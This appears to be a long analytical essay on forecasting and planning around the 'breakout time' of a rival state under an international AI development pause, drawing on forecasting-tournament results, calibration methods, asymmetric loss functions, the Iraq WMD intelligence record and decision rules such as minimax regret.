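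Combining forecasts also helps. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. But adding more forecasters can make the combined forecast less accurate. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared AI forecasting systems with ten professional forecasters. The ten best systems combined trailed the professionals by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question, while all 274 systems combined trailed by about 12. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the forecasters share.

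### How forecasters of AI progress have done

Most forecasters have expected AI progress to be slower than it was. The same error would make a breakout estimate too long, which is the dangerous direction for an agreement.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests from 2021 and 2023 in which forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on standard tests. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI later made on four tests, and domain experts gave 24.6%. For one of those tests, the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance by 2025.

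Forecasts of AI progress missed again this year. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them.

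Todd's record is useful because it includes ranges and an explanation of the misses. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts for a 2025 panel fell within the stated range, and in the other two cases progress was much faster than Todd forecast. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. A breakout analyst who averages an old doubling time with a recent one could repeat this mistake.

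Forecasters have sometimes missed in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that actual progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts it at 70–90%. Shortening every forecast would therefore be wrong, because the right correction depends on who made the forecast.

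A survey that asked people for 80% intervals tests ranges more directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's forecasts, made around the start of 2025, with the results at the end of the year.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
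| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so the last figure in that row may be out of date.)

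About 77% of all 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the ideal and far better than people do on general-knowledge questions. But they cover only seven outcomes, and when revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, a large share of the forecasters missed together. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. The questions also looked only a year ahead, along trends that were easy to plot.

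Forecasters should also have to beat a simple rule. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not outperform a program that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. A team that produces a breakout curve could score its inputs against a similar extrapolation. If the extrapolation does better, the team's expertise isn't improving that part of the estimate.

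### Why nobody can score the breakout estimate directly

If the rival never tries to break out, analysts have no outcome to compare with the forecast. If it tries and inspectors stop it after five months, analysts learn only that this breakout would have taken longer than five months, an outcome to which the illustrative curve assigned an 85% chance. If the rival succeeds within five months, an event with a 15% chance under the curve has happened, and one such event can't show that the curve was wrong.

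Even several breakouts would be a biased sample. A rival is more likely to try when it has secretly found a fast route, so completed breakouts would tend to take less time than one started at a random moment. The sample would also miss attempts that the rival abandoned without being discovered.

Forecasts of human-level AI have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a record of resolved forecasts for an event that has not happened, and that good calibration on precise, short-term questions may not carry over to vague, long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their views on risks up to 2100. Someone's accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is therefore little reason to place extra trust in their forecast of a three-year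 breakout.

The probability that the rival makes an attempt is easier to test, because it resembles questions that analysts already answer. One of the Canadian forecasts gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the coming six months. A government can score hundreds of such judgements about many states. However, Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical predictions in a well-known 2021 forecast of AI's future held up while the political and geopolitical ones mostly did not. A forecast of no attempt would also be scored as correct if the rival made an attempt that nobody discovered.

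### Scoring the inputs

Analysts can test parts of the estimate even if they can't test the total. Before states declare their chip stocks under an agreement, analysts could write down a range for each state and company, and later compare the ranges with the declarations. They could also forecast how many months each AI developer will need to match the leader's latest model, and how long a team with fewer chips will need to reproduce a new result. Reproduction times are particularly valuable because they are evidence of how strongly research speed depends on computing power, one of the largest sources of uncertainty in the simulation.

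It isn't always possible to establish what actually happened. About 20% of the numerical forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had ambiguous outcomes, typically because the analysts hadn't defined the event clearly enough. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI's speed-up of AI research as behind their forecast, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. They also remained very unsure how much computing power the largest training runs had used, even though well-known companies in their own country had carried them out.

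The tested quantities also differ somewhat from the ones that matter. A declaration reveals only the chips a state chose to declare. Reproduction times come from companies that work in the open, and a covert team might be slower, or much faster if it had stolen a model.

Each input's range can also be well calibrated when the combined forecast is not. Suppose a team's 10th percentiles for chip stocks and reproduction times are both well calibrated. If the errors are independent, both actual values should fall below them in about 1% of cases. If this happens in 5% of cases, the errors are linked, and the simulation has to allow for that. Evaluators should therefore record which misses occur together.

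Checking the fast tail takes far more cases than checking the middle of the curve. Suppose an analyst's 10th percentiles are really 20th percentiles, so the truth falls below them twice as often as it should. In 20 tests, the analyst would still have about a 21% chance of two or fewer such misses, which would look like perfect calibration. A set of 100 tests would usually reveal the fault, because it would produce an average of 20 misses instead of 10. To support a claim that an outcome has at most a 1% chance, evaluators would need about 300 independent tests with no misses. With the dozens of reproduction times that developers might supply, analysts can hope to check a 10th percentile but not a 1st.

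### Rehearsing a breakout

A government could also ask a team to hide a project on its own territory while inspectors who don't know the site look for it. The team might have to install a fixed number of chips and train a harmless model to an agreed test score. Analysts would give ranges beforehand for the set-up delay, training time and detection time, then score them against the results. The exercise would produce real outcomes for stages that market data don't cover, such as buying transformers without attracting attention.

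These results can show that a fast breakout is possible but cannot rule one out. If a team finishes in three months, any analyst who had called a three-month breakout under those conditions nearly impossible was wrong. If the team needs a year, a rival with better engineers might still need only three months. A hired team may lack a state's money, its control over suppliers and its power to silence witnesses. But it works towards a result that someone has already achieved, while a real covert programme might have to discover new methods.

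Exercises are expensive, so there would be few of them. If five equally capable teams tried independently, the chance that any of them finished within the fastest tenth of possible times would be only 41%. Raising that chance to 90% would take 22 teams. A planner worried about a 10% risk needs to know the cutoff for that fastest tenth, and the fastest time in a small set of exercises is usually slower than the cutoff, even if the teams are as good as the rival's.

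### Weighting experts by test questions

Experts will still have to supply judgements that no data can settle. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a way to decide how much weight to give each expert. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for a set of test questions, usually ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below a calibrated expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

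The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. Suppose two experts answer ten questions. Expert A's four bands contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a score of about 0.83. Expert B's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a score of about 0.002. Only four of the ten answers fall inside B's 90% intervals, about as bad as the usual laboratory results. The organisers multiply each expert's score by a measure of how sharp the expert's ranges are, then use the results as weights to average the experts' curves. B would have to score hundreds of times higher than A on sharpness to count equally, and organisers often exclude experts whose calibration scores are as low as B's.

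The method weights experts by demonstrated skill rather than seniority, and it tests them on numerical estimates, which are the kind of judgement a breakout estimate needs. AI forecasting systems could take the same test. But over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would see an average of only 0.5 true answers fall below their 5th percentile, so the weights depend mostly on the middle of the curve and on gross overconfidence. The choice of questions also matters, because an expert who does well on last year's chip shipments may know nothing about how a state hides a laboratory.

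Analysts can use a panel's test results to correct its range as well as to choose its members. Suppose that on 100 questions about chips and reproduction times, 20 true values were lower than the panel's 10th percentiles. If the illustrative estimate had the same fault, its 10th percentile of 4 months would really be a 20th percentile. Widening the lognormal curve to fit, while keeping the median at 12 months, would lower the 10th percentile to about 2.3 months. This correction assumes that the panel's errors about breakout resemble its errors on the test, but a stolen model or a sudden breakthrough may have no counterpart among the 100 questions.

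## The unequal costs of planning on too much or too little time

Even with a calibrated range, planners have to pick a single breakout time, because inspectors need one timetable and ministers need one deadline. Governments design an agreement's monitoring and responses around this planning figure. It will almost certainly turn out too long or too short, so the best figure depends on how much harm each error would do.

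### What each error costs

Suppose governments plan on a breakout time of 12 months, and detection and response together take all 12. If the rival needs only 8 months, it will have the forbidden capability for 4 months before any countermeasure takes effect. In that time it could build a lead that nobody can close, or lose control of the system it has made.

Planning on too little time does harm more gradually, by requiring inspectors to visit more often and see more. In Gan's model, a rival with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security.

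A government that thinks it has little time may also demand lower limits on chips and training runs, which would block useful work in medicine or science as well as dangerous work. If it believes it has one month, it can't wait for a second set of satellite pictures before acting. It will accuse the rival on weaker evidence, and sometimes the rival will have done nothing wrong. If the government responds by restarting its own programme, a false accusation could end the pause.

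The greatest harm may be having no agreement. In Gan's main example, once the response window (the time available to act on a secret advance) falls below 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. As computing power grows, the window shrinks to that length 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile until month 31.8, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start. On these assumptions, a government that believed the window was 4 months when it was 12 would reject a treaty that would benefit both sides.

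Having no treaty may be as dangerous as a breakout. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists catastrophic misuse, a great-power war and loss of control of AI among the possible results of an uncoordinated race. It also warns that agreements resting on verification alone would become unstable if important states believed that a cheater could gain a decisive lead. Underestimating the breakout time could encourage that belief. Planners therefore can't assume, as many did in the Cold War, that the cautious error is the less harmful one.

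### The percentile rule

A simple model turns these losses into a planning figure of q months. Suppose that each month by which q is too long causes a loss of D, and each month by which it is too short causes a loss of W. Let F(q) be the probability that breakout takes less than q months.

Now lengthen the figure slightly. If breakout takes less time than q, the error grows, which adds D × F(q) to the expected cost for each month of lengthening. If breakout takes more time than q, the error shrinks, which saves W × (1 − F(q)). The planner should keep lengthening the figure until the two amounts are equal:

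D × F(q) = W × (1 − F(q)), so F(q) = W ÷ (W + D)

The best planning figure is therefore the percentile W/(W + D), which is the 10th percentile if D is nine times W. The illustrative curve gives a 21% chance of breakout within 6 months. Planning on one more month would add 0.21 × 9 = 1.9 units of expected cost and save only 0.79, so 6 months is already too long.

| Cost of a month too long to a month too short (D to W) | Percentile | Illustrative planning figure (months) |
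|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 12 |
| 3 to 1 | 25th | 6.7 |
| 9 to 1 | 10th | 4 |
| 19 to 1 | 5th | 2.9 |
| 99 to 1 | 1st | 1.6 |

The planner doesn't need to know the ratio exactly. If the true ratio is 19 to 1, planning on 4 months instead of 2.9 raises the expected cost by only about 3%, while planning on the 12-month median nearly quadruples it.

The choice of D should allow for the chance that the rival never tries to break out, because the treaty's inspections cost something every month whether it tries or not. Suppose that, if the rival did try, planning on a month too many would do 90 times as much harm as planning on a month too few, and that the chance of an attempt during the agreement is 10%. The effective ratio is then 9 to 1, which gives a D of 4 months. A planner who forgot the 10% would use 90 to 1 and, with the same breakout estimate, plan on 1.7 months. The chance of an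 attempt also depends on the decision, since weaker monitoring makes cheating more attractive, so a planner who relaxes the inspections should assume a higher chance.

Economists know this rule from the newsvendor problem. A seller buys newspapers for 90 cents and sells them for a dollar, so she loses 90 cents on each unsold copy and 10 cents on each missed sale. Her best order is the 10th percentile of demand. Francis Edgeworth worked on a version of the problem in 1888 to find how much cash a bank should keep in reserve.

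Forecasters usually measured errors by their squares, which treats estimates that are too long and too short alike. For the illustrative estimate, this would mean planning on the mean of 17 months, which is usually too long. In a 1969 paper reprinted in *Essays in Econometrics*, the economist Clive Granger (2001) objected that squared errors are not a realistic measure of cost in economics and management. He proposed adding a constant to the forecast to allow for unequal costs, and showed that the constant is easy to calculate when each cost rises in proportion to the error. If each month of planning on too much time costs nine times as much as each month of planning on too little, the constant for the illustrative estimate is minus 8 months, which lowers the forecast from the median of 12 months to 4. Costs that follow this pattern are now called lin-lin loss or pinball loss, and both terms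 appear in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025).

Any planning figure implies a cost ratio, even if nobody chose one. Finke considers how much notice a state should have to give before leaving an AI agreement. Members need to be free to respond before a country outside the agreement catches up with them. Finke compares a notice period of 4 months with the fastest completion of a frontier data centre so far, which also took about 4 months. If builders had completed nine comparable data centres, the next one would have a one in ten chance of beating the record, so planning on the record would imply a cost ratio of 9 to 1. With 99 data centres, it would imply 99 to 1. Planning on the fastest time so far therefore becomes more cautious as more data centres are completed.

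### Losses that don't build up month by month

The percentile rule treats a breakout that beats the response by one day as almost harmless, with a loss of only about a thirtieth of D. That is wrong for some capabilities, because a rival that needs only a day to release a dangerous system may do as much harm with one day as with a year.

Suppose instead that every breakout that beats the response causes the same loss, K, however narrow its lead. Lengthening the planning figure slightly then adds an expected loss of K times the chance that breakout finishes within the added time, but still avoids a loss of W for each month of needless strictness it prevents. The best figure is the first point at which the monthly rate of breakout, among breakouts not yet finished, rises to W/K. On the illustrative curve, that rate is about 5.7% at 4 months, so 4 months is the best figure if a successful breakout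 causes as much loss as about 18 months of needless strictness.

The planning figure is more sensitive to the stakes when the loss is fixed. Doubling K shortens it from 4 months to about 2.1, whereas doubling D from 9 to 18 under the percentile rule shortens it only to 3. If K is equivalent to less than about 15 months of needless strictness, the plan with the lowest expected loss has no monitoring, because any protection would add more expected loss than it prevented.

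A fixed loss suits a capability that does its damage at once, such as help with a biological attack, but the length of the lead matters more in a contest over AI research. Gan finds that an agreement between two equally advanced countries holds only if a cheat's lead would have to be at least as long as the 6.89-month critical window to be decisive.

The cost of added strictness isn't constant either. Under the rule of thumb that inspecting ten times as fast costs ten times as much, shortening the planning figure from 12 months to 9 raises the cost of inspection by a third, while shortening it from 4 months to 1 quadruples it. If the terms become strict enough, one side will refuse to sign. Suppose the strictest acceptable treaty allowed 3 months for detection and response. Insisting on the 2.9 months that the planning rule gives at 19 to 1 would then mean no treaty. The planner would be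 choosing between a treaty under which an attempted breakout had about a 5% chance of beating the response and a race with no inspections.

### A cost that grows exponentially

LINEX loss, short for "linear-exponential", is a compromise between steady costs and a single fixed loss. The economist Hal Varian introduced it in 1975, and Arnold Zellner developed it in 1986. If x is the planning figure minus the true breakout time, the loss is

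L(x) = b × (e^(ax) − ax − 1)

When a is positive, the loss grows exponentially if the figure is too high and roughly linearly if it is too low. The constant b sets only the overall scale. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) uses a negative a for flood forecasting, because predicting too little water is worse than predicting too much. For breakout time, a needs to be positive because assuming too many months is usually more dangerous than assuming too few.

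Small errors in either direction produce about the same loss, but large ones do not. With a and b both equal to 1, an estimate one unit too long produces about twice the loss of one that is one unit too short. At four units, the loss is 49.6 for an estimate that is too long and 3.0 for one that is too short. The loss also depends heavily on a. According to *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023), lowering a from 1 to 0.8 reduces the loss for an estimate four units too long from 49.6 to 20.3.

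Zellner found that when the forecast follows a bell curve, the best estimate is the mean minus a/2 times the variance. Because the illustrative estimate is lognormal, a planner can apply this formula to the logarithm of the time and convert the answer back into months. The planning figure is 8.3 months for a = 1, 5.8 for a = 2, 4.0 for a = 3 and 2.8 for a = 4. On this scale, errors are measured by the ratio of planned time to true time. At a = 3, the loss from planning on twice the true time is about four times the loss from planning on half of it, and the loss from planning on ten times the true time is about 170 times the loss from planning on a tenth.

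LINEX accounts for how badly a plan could fail, which the percentile rule ignores. The 10th percentile stays at 4 months whether the fastest tenth of breakouts take three months or three days. But LINEX therefore depends on the fastest breakouts, the part of the curve that analysts know least about. Allowing for a 5% chance of a tenfold breakthrough lowers the 10th percentile from 4 months to 3.2, but it lowers the LINEX figure at a = 3 from 4 months to 1.1.

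Choosing a value for *a* is also hard. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) reports that earlier users asked experts, tried a grid of values or fixed a reasonable value in advance, and that none of these methods guides someone with a different problem. A minister can discuss whether a month of error in one direction is 9 or 99 times as bad as a month in the other, but few could say whether *a* should be 2 or 4. LINEX is therefore more useful as a check. If it gives a much shorter planning figure than the percentile rule, planners should examine the evidence for very fast breakouts before they settle on a number.

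### Where the caution belongs

All these calculations assume that the planner starts with an honest curve and then allows for the consequences of error. Some people would rather have the analysts shift the estimate towards safety before the planner receives it.

The case for leaning toward a shorter estimate is that leaders may remember only a single number. In its *Case Study* of the Iraq failures (2005), an American presidential commission observed that the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief were too short to convey much doubt and that their headlines conveyed none. A president who remembers only "about a year" will plan on the median. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, the expected cost of that plan is more than double that of planning on 4 months. Giving people the whole distribution may not be enough. Schweitzer and Cachon found in 2000 that people playing the newspaper seller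 ordered too close to average demand, even though they knew the distribution and the costs.

But one estimate serves several decisions. An inspection agency setting a timetable has reason to fear an estimate that is too long, while a general deciding whether to bomb a suspected data centre has reason to fear one that is too short, because the attack can't be undone. If analysts shorten the estimate to be safe for the agency, they push the general towards a rash attack. *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions* (Granger, 1999) concludes that forecasters generally need to supply the whole predicted distribution, and that the mean is the best forecast only in a very limited class of situations. How much worse one error is than the other is also a political judgement, and ministers can't debate it if it is hidden inside an estimate.

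Hiding caution in an estimate can also lead the next person to add more. Suppose an analyst believes the illustrative curve but, to be safe, reports its 10th percentile, 4 months, as the best guess. The planner mistakes this for the median. The planner also knows that breakout could easily take a third of the expected time, so divides by three and designs the treaty for 1.3 months.

On the analyst's curve, breakout has only about a 0.5% chance of taking less than 1.3 months. By the percentile rule, planning on 1.3 months is right only if overestimating breakout time by a month is about 190 times as bad as underestimating it by a month. The analyst and the planner each wanted a ratio of 9 to 1. Inspection would also cost about three times as much as under a 4-month plan. If a minister then divided the planning figure by three again, it would fall to 13 or 14 days, and the implied ratio would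 be more than 16,000 to 1.

It is better to keep the estimate unbiased and apply caution when making the decision. Analysts can still lead with a single memorable figure, such as "a one in ten chance of less than 4 months", which is much safer to remember than "about a year". They must never present this figure as a best guess. One named official should choose how to weigh the harm of planning on too much time against that of planning on too little, so that nobody else adds a margin. Numbers do lose their labels as they pass between offices, but a planner who is unsure whether 4 months includes a safety margin can ask for the median.

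### Two opposite errors about Iraq

American and British intelligence made both kinds of error about Iraq within twelve years. In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves the government's main intelligence assessments, thought Iraq would need at least three years before it could produce material for a bomb and another year to have enough for one. The committee assumed Iraq was enriching uranium only with centrifuges. After the 1991 Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had investigated four enrichment methods, and concluded that without the war Iraq could have built its first weapon by 1993.

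In September 1990 the JIC described a faster route, a crash programme that would use nuclear material from Iraq's civilian sites. It said this could conceivably produce one untested weapon by the end of the year, but called the technical difficulties "virtually insurmountable". Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had begun a crash programme in August 1990, aiming for a weapon within a year, and had later abandoned it. Iraq didn't have enough material, so the committee's doubts were justified. But Iraq had tried a route that the committee thought almost hopeless, and planners had no probability to assign to it.

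According to the American commission, the discoveries of 1991 strongly influenced the agencies' assessments through the 1990s and beyond. In the mid-1990s, the agencies estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon once it had a dedicated programme. In 1997 they noted that they couldn't tell whether that period had already begun. When Iraq was caught buying high-strength aluminium tubes in 2001, the CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges. During 2002, analysts began to worry that they might be facing another surprise like the one in 1991.

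The American estimate of October 2002 stated with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It predicted that Iraq would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not likely before 2007 to 2009. Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, and post-war investigators concluded that the tubes were best explained as rocket parts. The estimate also wrongly stated that Iraq had biological weapons and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons.

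The main error about Iraq's nuclear program in 2002 was about whether Iraq was trying to build a weapon. The five-to-seven-year figure was a breakout time, so finding that Iraq had never restarted its program did not show how long a restart would have taken. The State Department's intelligence bureau treated the two questions separately and saw no compelling reason to think that the five to seven years had started.

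After 1991, analysts had good reason to give more weight to hidden programmes and unfamiliar technical routes, which would have widened their range of estimates to include shorter times. The commission found that they went much further and required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They treated Iraq's explanation of the tubes as a cover story, and intelligence officers dismissed as disinformation sources' denials that the weapons existed. In twelve years, the agencies produced no analysis of the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks.

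Fear of repeating the earlier mistake was only one cause. The commission also blamed poor collection, careless technical work and a source who had invented his evidence, and it found no sign that political pressure had altered the judgements. As late as December 2000, the American agencies saw no major steps towards rebuilding Iraq's nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) also separated the assessments made before 2002 from those made between then and the war. But some people lived through both errors. In *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*, Pollack recalls that before the Gulf War, CIA colleagues greatly overestimated how long Iraq would need to build a bomb. By 2001, intelligence officials had convinced Pollack, then on the White House staff, that Iraq was only years away from one, and in 2002 Pollack published a book arguing for an invasion.

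Britain's estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons show how a worst-case estimate can stop being labelled as one. Before the Gulf War, the JIC gave military commanders a figure of 6,000 to 10,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and clearly stated that this assumed Iraq's factories had run at full capacity for two years. After May 1991, the JIC no longer explained in its assessments that its figures rested on the same worst case. Anyone who compared Iraq's declarations with those figures was likely to find a shortfall, and Iraq's record of deception made the shortfall look like a hidden stockpile. Iraq later declared that it had made 3,859 tonnes over the whole programme and had used most of its filled weapons against Iran, though inspectors couldn't fully verify this.

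The 2004 Butler Report, quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, found signs that the Joint Intelligence Committee had made over-cautious or worst-case estimates without always saying so. The report was much more favourable about the committee's nuclear assessments from the 1990s. In those, the committee identified where earlier assessments had been wrong, explained why, and considered other explanations of the evidence, even though inspectors had proved the nuclear analysts wrong in 1991.

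## Choosing under uncertainty: expected cost, minimax and minimax regret

The percentile rule assumes that planners trust one curve and can set any deadline. Governments more often have to choose among a few regimes, each a package of inspections and prepared responses, and officials may doubt the curve. Statisticians and economists have proposed several rules for such choices, and these rules can lead to different treaties even when the facts are the same.

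Suppose a government can choose among three regimes that detect a violation and respond within 2, 4 and 10 months. Over the life of the agreement, they cost 40, 20 and 8 units respectively. A successful breakout costs 1,000 units no matter how narrowly it beats the response, and there is a 10% chance that the rival attempts one. These figures, like the breakout estimate, are illustrative.

### Expected cost

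The expected cost of a regime is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the advice to choose the option with the best expected result back to the late 1700s. Here the calculation is

expected cost = cost of the regime + attempt probability × chance that breakout beats the regime × 1,000

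| Regime | Cost | Chance that an attempted breakout beats it | Expected loss from breakout | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-month | 40 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 41.8 |
| 4-month | 20 | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 10-month | 8 | 42% | 41.6 | 49.6 |

The 4-month regime is the best choice unless the attempt probability is above about 25% or below about 4%. Above 25% the 2-month regime is better, and below 4% the 10-month regime is. If the attempt probability is 10%, the 2-month regime is worth its extra cost of 20 units only if a breakout would cost more than about 2,450 units.

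### Minimax and the assumed floor

Minimax needs no probabilities. The planner finds each regime's highest possible cost and chooses the regime where it is lowest. The statistician Abraham Wald made the rule central to his theory of statistical decisions, published as a book in 1950. Economists who count benefits instead of costs call it maximin.

A planner who uses minimax still has to decide which breakout times are possible. If the rival needs at least 3 months, the 2-month regime can't fail, so its cost never exceeds 40. The other two could fail, with total costs of 1,020 and 1,008, so the planner chooses the 2-month regime. If an analyst then shows that breakout could take only 1 month, all three regimes could fail, with total costs of 1,040, 1,020 and 1,008. The 10-month regime has the lowest of these, so the planner switches to the weakest inspections after learning that the rival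 could break out sooner.

| Shortest breakout time thought possible | Choice under minimax | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months or more | 10-month regime | 10-month regime |
| 4 to 10 months | 4-month regime | 4-month regime |
| 2 to 4 months | 2-month regime | 2-month regime |
| Under 2 months | 10-month regime | 2-month regime |

Anderson and Zachary (2022) point out in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* that if every option does badly in some disaster, minimax favours the one that is least bad there, even if the differences are tiny and that option does much worse in every other scenario. Since breakout estimates have no natural lower limit, an official who wanted weak inspections could get them under minimax by arguing that the rival was faster than anyone had thought.

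A defender of minimax could sensibly leave out any scenario that no regime can handle, but that means judging each regime by the difference it makes, which is the idea behind minimax regret.

### Minimax regret

The regret of an option in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best option for that scenario. A planner who follows minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951).

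| Scenario | Regret of 2-month regime | Regret of 4-month regime | Regret of 10-month regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt, or breakout takes 10 months or more | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Breakout takes 4 to 10 months | 20 | 0 | 988 |
| Breakout takes 2 to 4 months | 0 | 980 | 968 |
| Breakout takes under 2 months | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 32 | 980 | 988 |

The 2-month regime has the smallest maximum regret whether the floor is 3 months or 1 month. Breakouts of under 2 months no longer determine the choice, because the total cost of such a breakout differs by at most 32 between regimes. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 under minimax regret and 0.343 under minimax.

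Minimax regret can still lead a planner to overspend. It rules out the 4-month regime because of a regret of 980 that arises only if the rival attempts a breakout and needs between 2 and 4 months. On the illustrative figures, the chance of that is about 0.8%, but the planner would make the same choice if it were one in a million. A planner using minimax regret would favour the 2-month regime at any price up to 514 units, while one minimizing expected cost would pay no more than about 28.

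Another objection is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice. Suppose a minister proposes joint AI research with the rival and no inspections. This would bring a benefit of 1,000 if the rival never attempted a breakout but cost 1,100 if it did. If there is no attempt, each inspection regime now has a large regret, because the government has missed the benefit of joint research. The largest regrets become 1,040 for the 2-month regime, 1,020 for the 4-month regime and 1,008 for the 10-month regime. Joint research has a largest regret of 1,092, so the planner rejects it, but switches from the 2-month regime, which has the strictest inspections, to the 10-month regime, which has the weakest, because the 10-month regime now has the lowest largest regret.

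Anderson and Zachary prove that adding a suitable extra option can turn any option that is the single cheapest in at least one scenario into the minimax regret choice. They warn that people can exploit this. Britain's National Grid used minimax regret in its yearly decisions about which reinforcements to the electricity network to start. In one of Anderson and Zachary's invented examples, the planner builds two projects if a third is unavailable, but only one of those two if the third is available, even though it never builds the third.

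Some theorists accept that minimax regret depends on which options are listed, since regret by definition compares a choice with what else the planner could have done. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the study of which general principles lead to which decision rule, and later work found a set of principles that only minimax regret satisfies. But anyone who uses the rule for a treaty should fix the list of options before calculating, and check whether removing a rejected option changes the result.

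### A cap on the chance of failure

Officials may prefer to set a limit on risk and then choose the cheapest regime that meets it. The operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper developed the mathematics of this approach, called chance-constrained programming, in the late 1950s. If the limit is a 5% chance that an attempted breakout beats the regime, only the 2-month regime qualifies.

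The wording of the cap matters as much as the percentage. Suppose the 5% cap applies to residual risk, the chance that the rival both attempts a breakout and succeeds. If the probability of an attempt is 10%, the residual risk is 0.2% for the 2-month regime, 1% for the 4-month regime and 4.2% for the 10-month regime. All three meet the cap, so the planner chooses the cheapest. The wording again determines whether the planner chooses the strictest inspections or the weakest.

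A cap is easy to explain and audit, but it leaves its trade-off implicit. The 2-month regime costs 20 units more than the 4-month one and lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds by about 8 percentage points. A government that adopts the 5% cap is therefore acting as if the probability of an attempt were above about 25% or the cost of a breakout were above about 2,450 units.

Insisting on the cap may also rule out an agreement. In Gan's main example, holding a secret breakout's chance of success to 5% would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country would accept, even at the start of the pause.

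### Whether the rival is a pure opponent

Minimax makes most sense in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player gains the other loses. An opponent in such a game chooses the move that hurts you most because it also helps them most, so expecting the worst is an accurate forecast.

Parties to an AI agreement also have interests in common. In Gan's main example, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without a timely response receives 3.2, and the country left behind receives 0.6. These values are illustrative, and their order matters more than their size. The rival is tempted to cheat, but it would lose 1.5 if mutual restraint turned into a race. A pure opponent would accept that loss only if the other side lost more. Planning for a rival that always does the most harmful thing therefore leaves out the shared interest in restraint,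 which is the main reason for signing the agreement.

Breakout time also depends partly on things the rival can't choose, such as how hard the remaining research is. Minimax assumes the worst case for these too, as if the rival had chosen them. The rival does choose when to start, which site to use and whether to work openly, and it will look for the weakest point in the inspections. A reasonable compromise is to assume the rival makes the most damaging of these choices, and to use probabilities for the difficulty of the research.

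### Whether the probabilities exist

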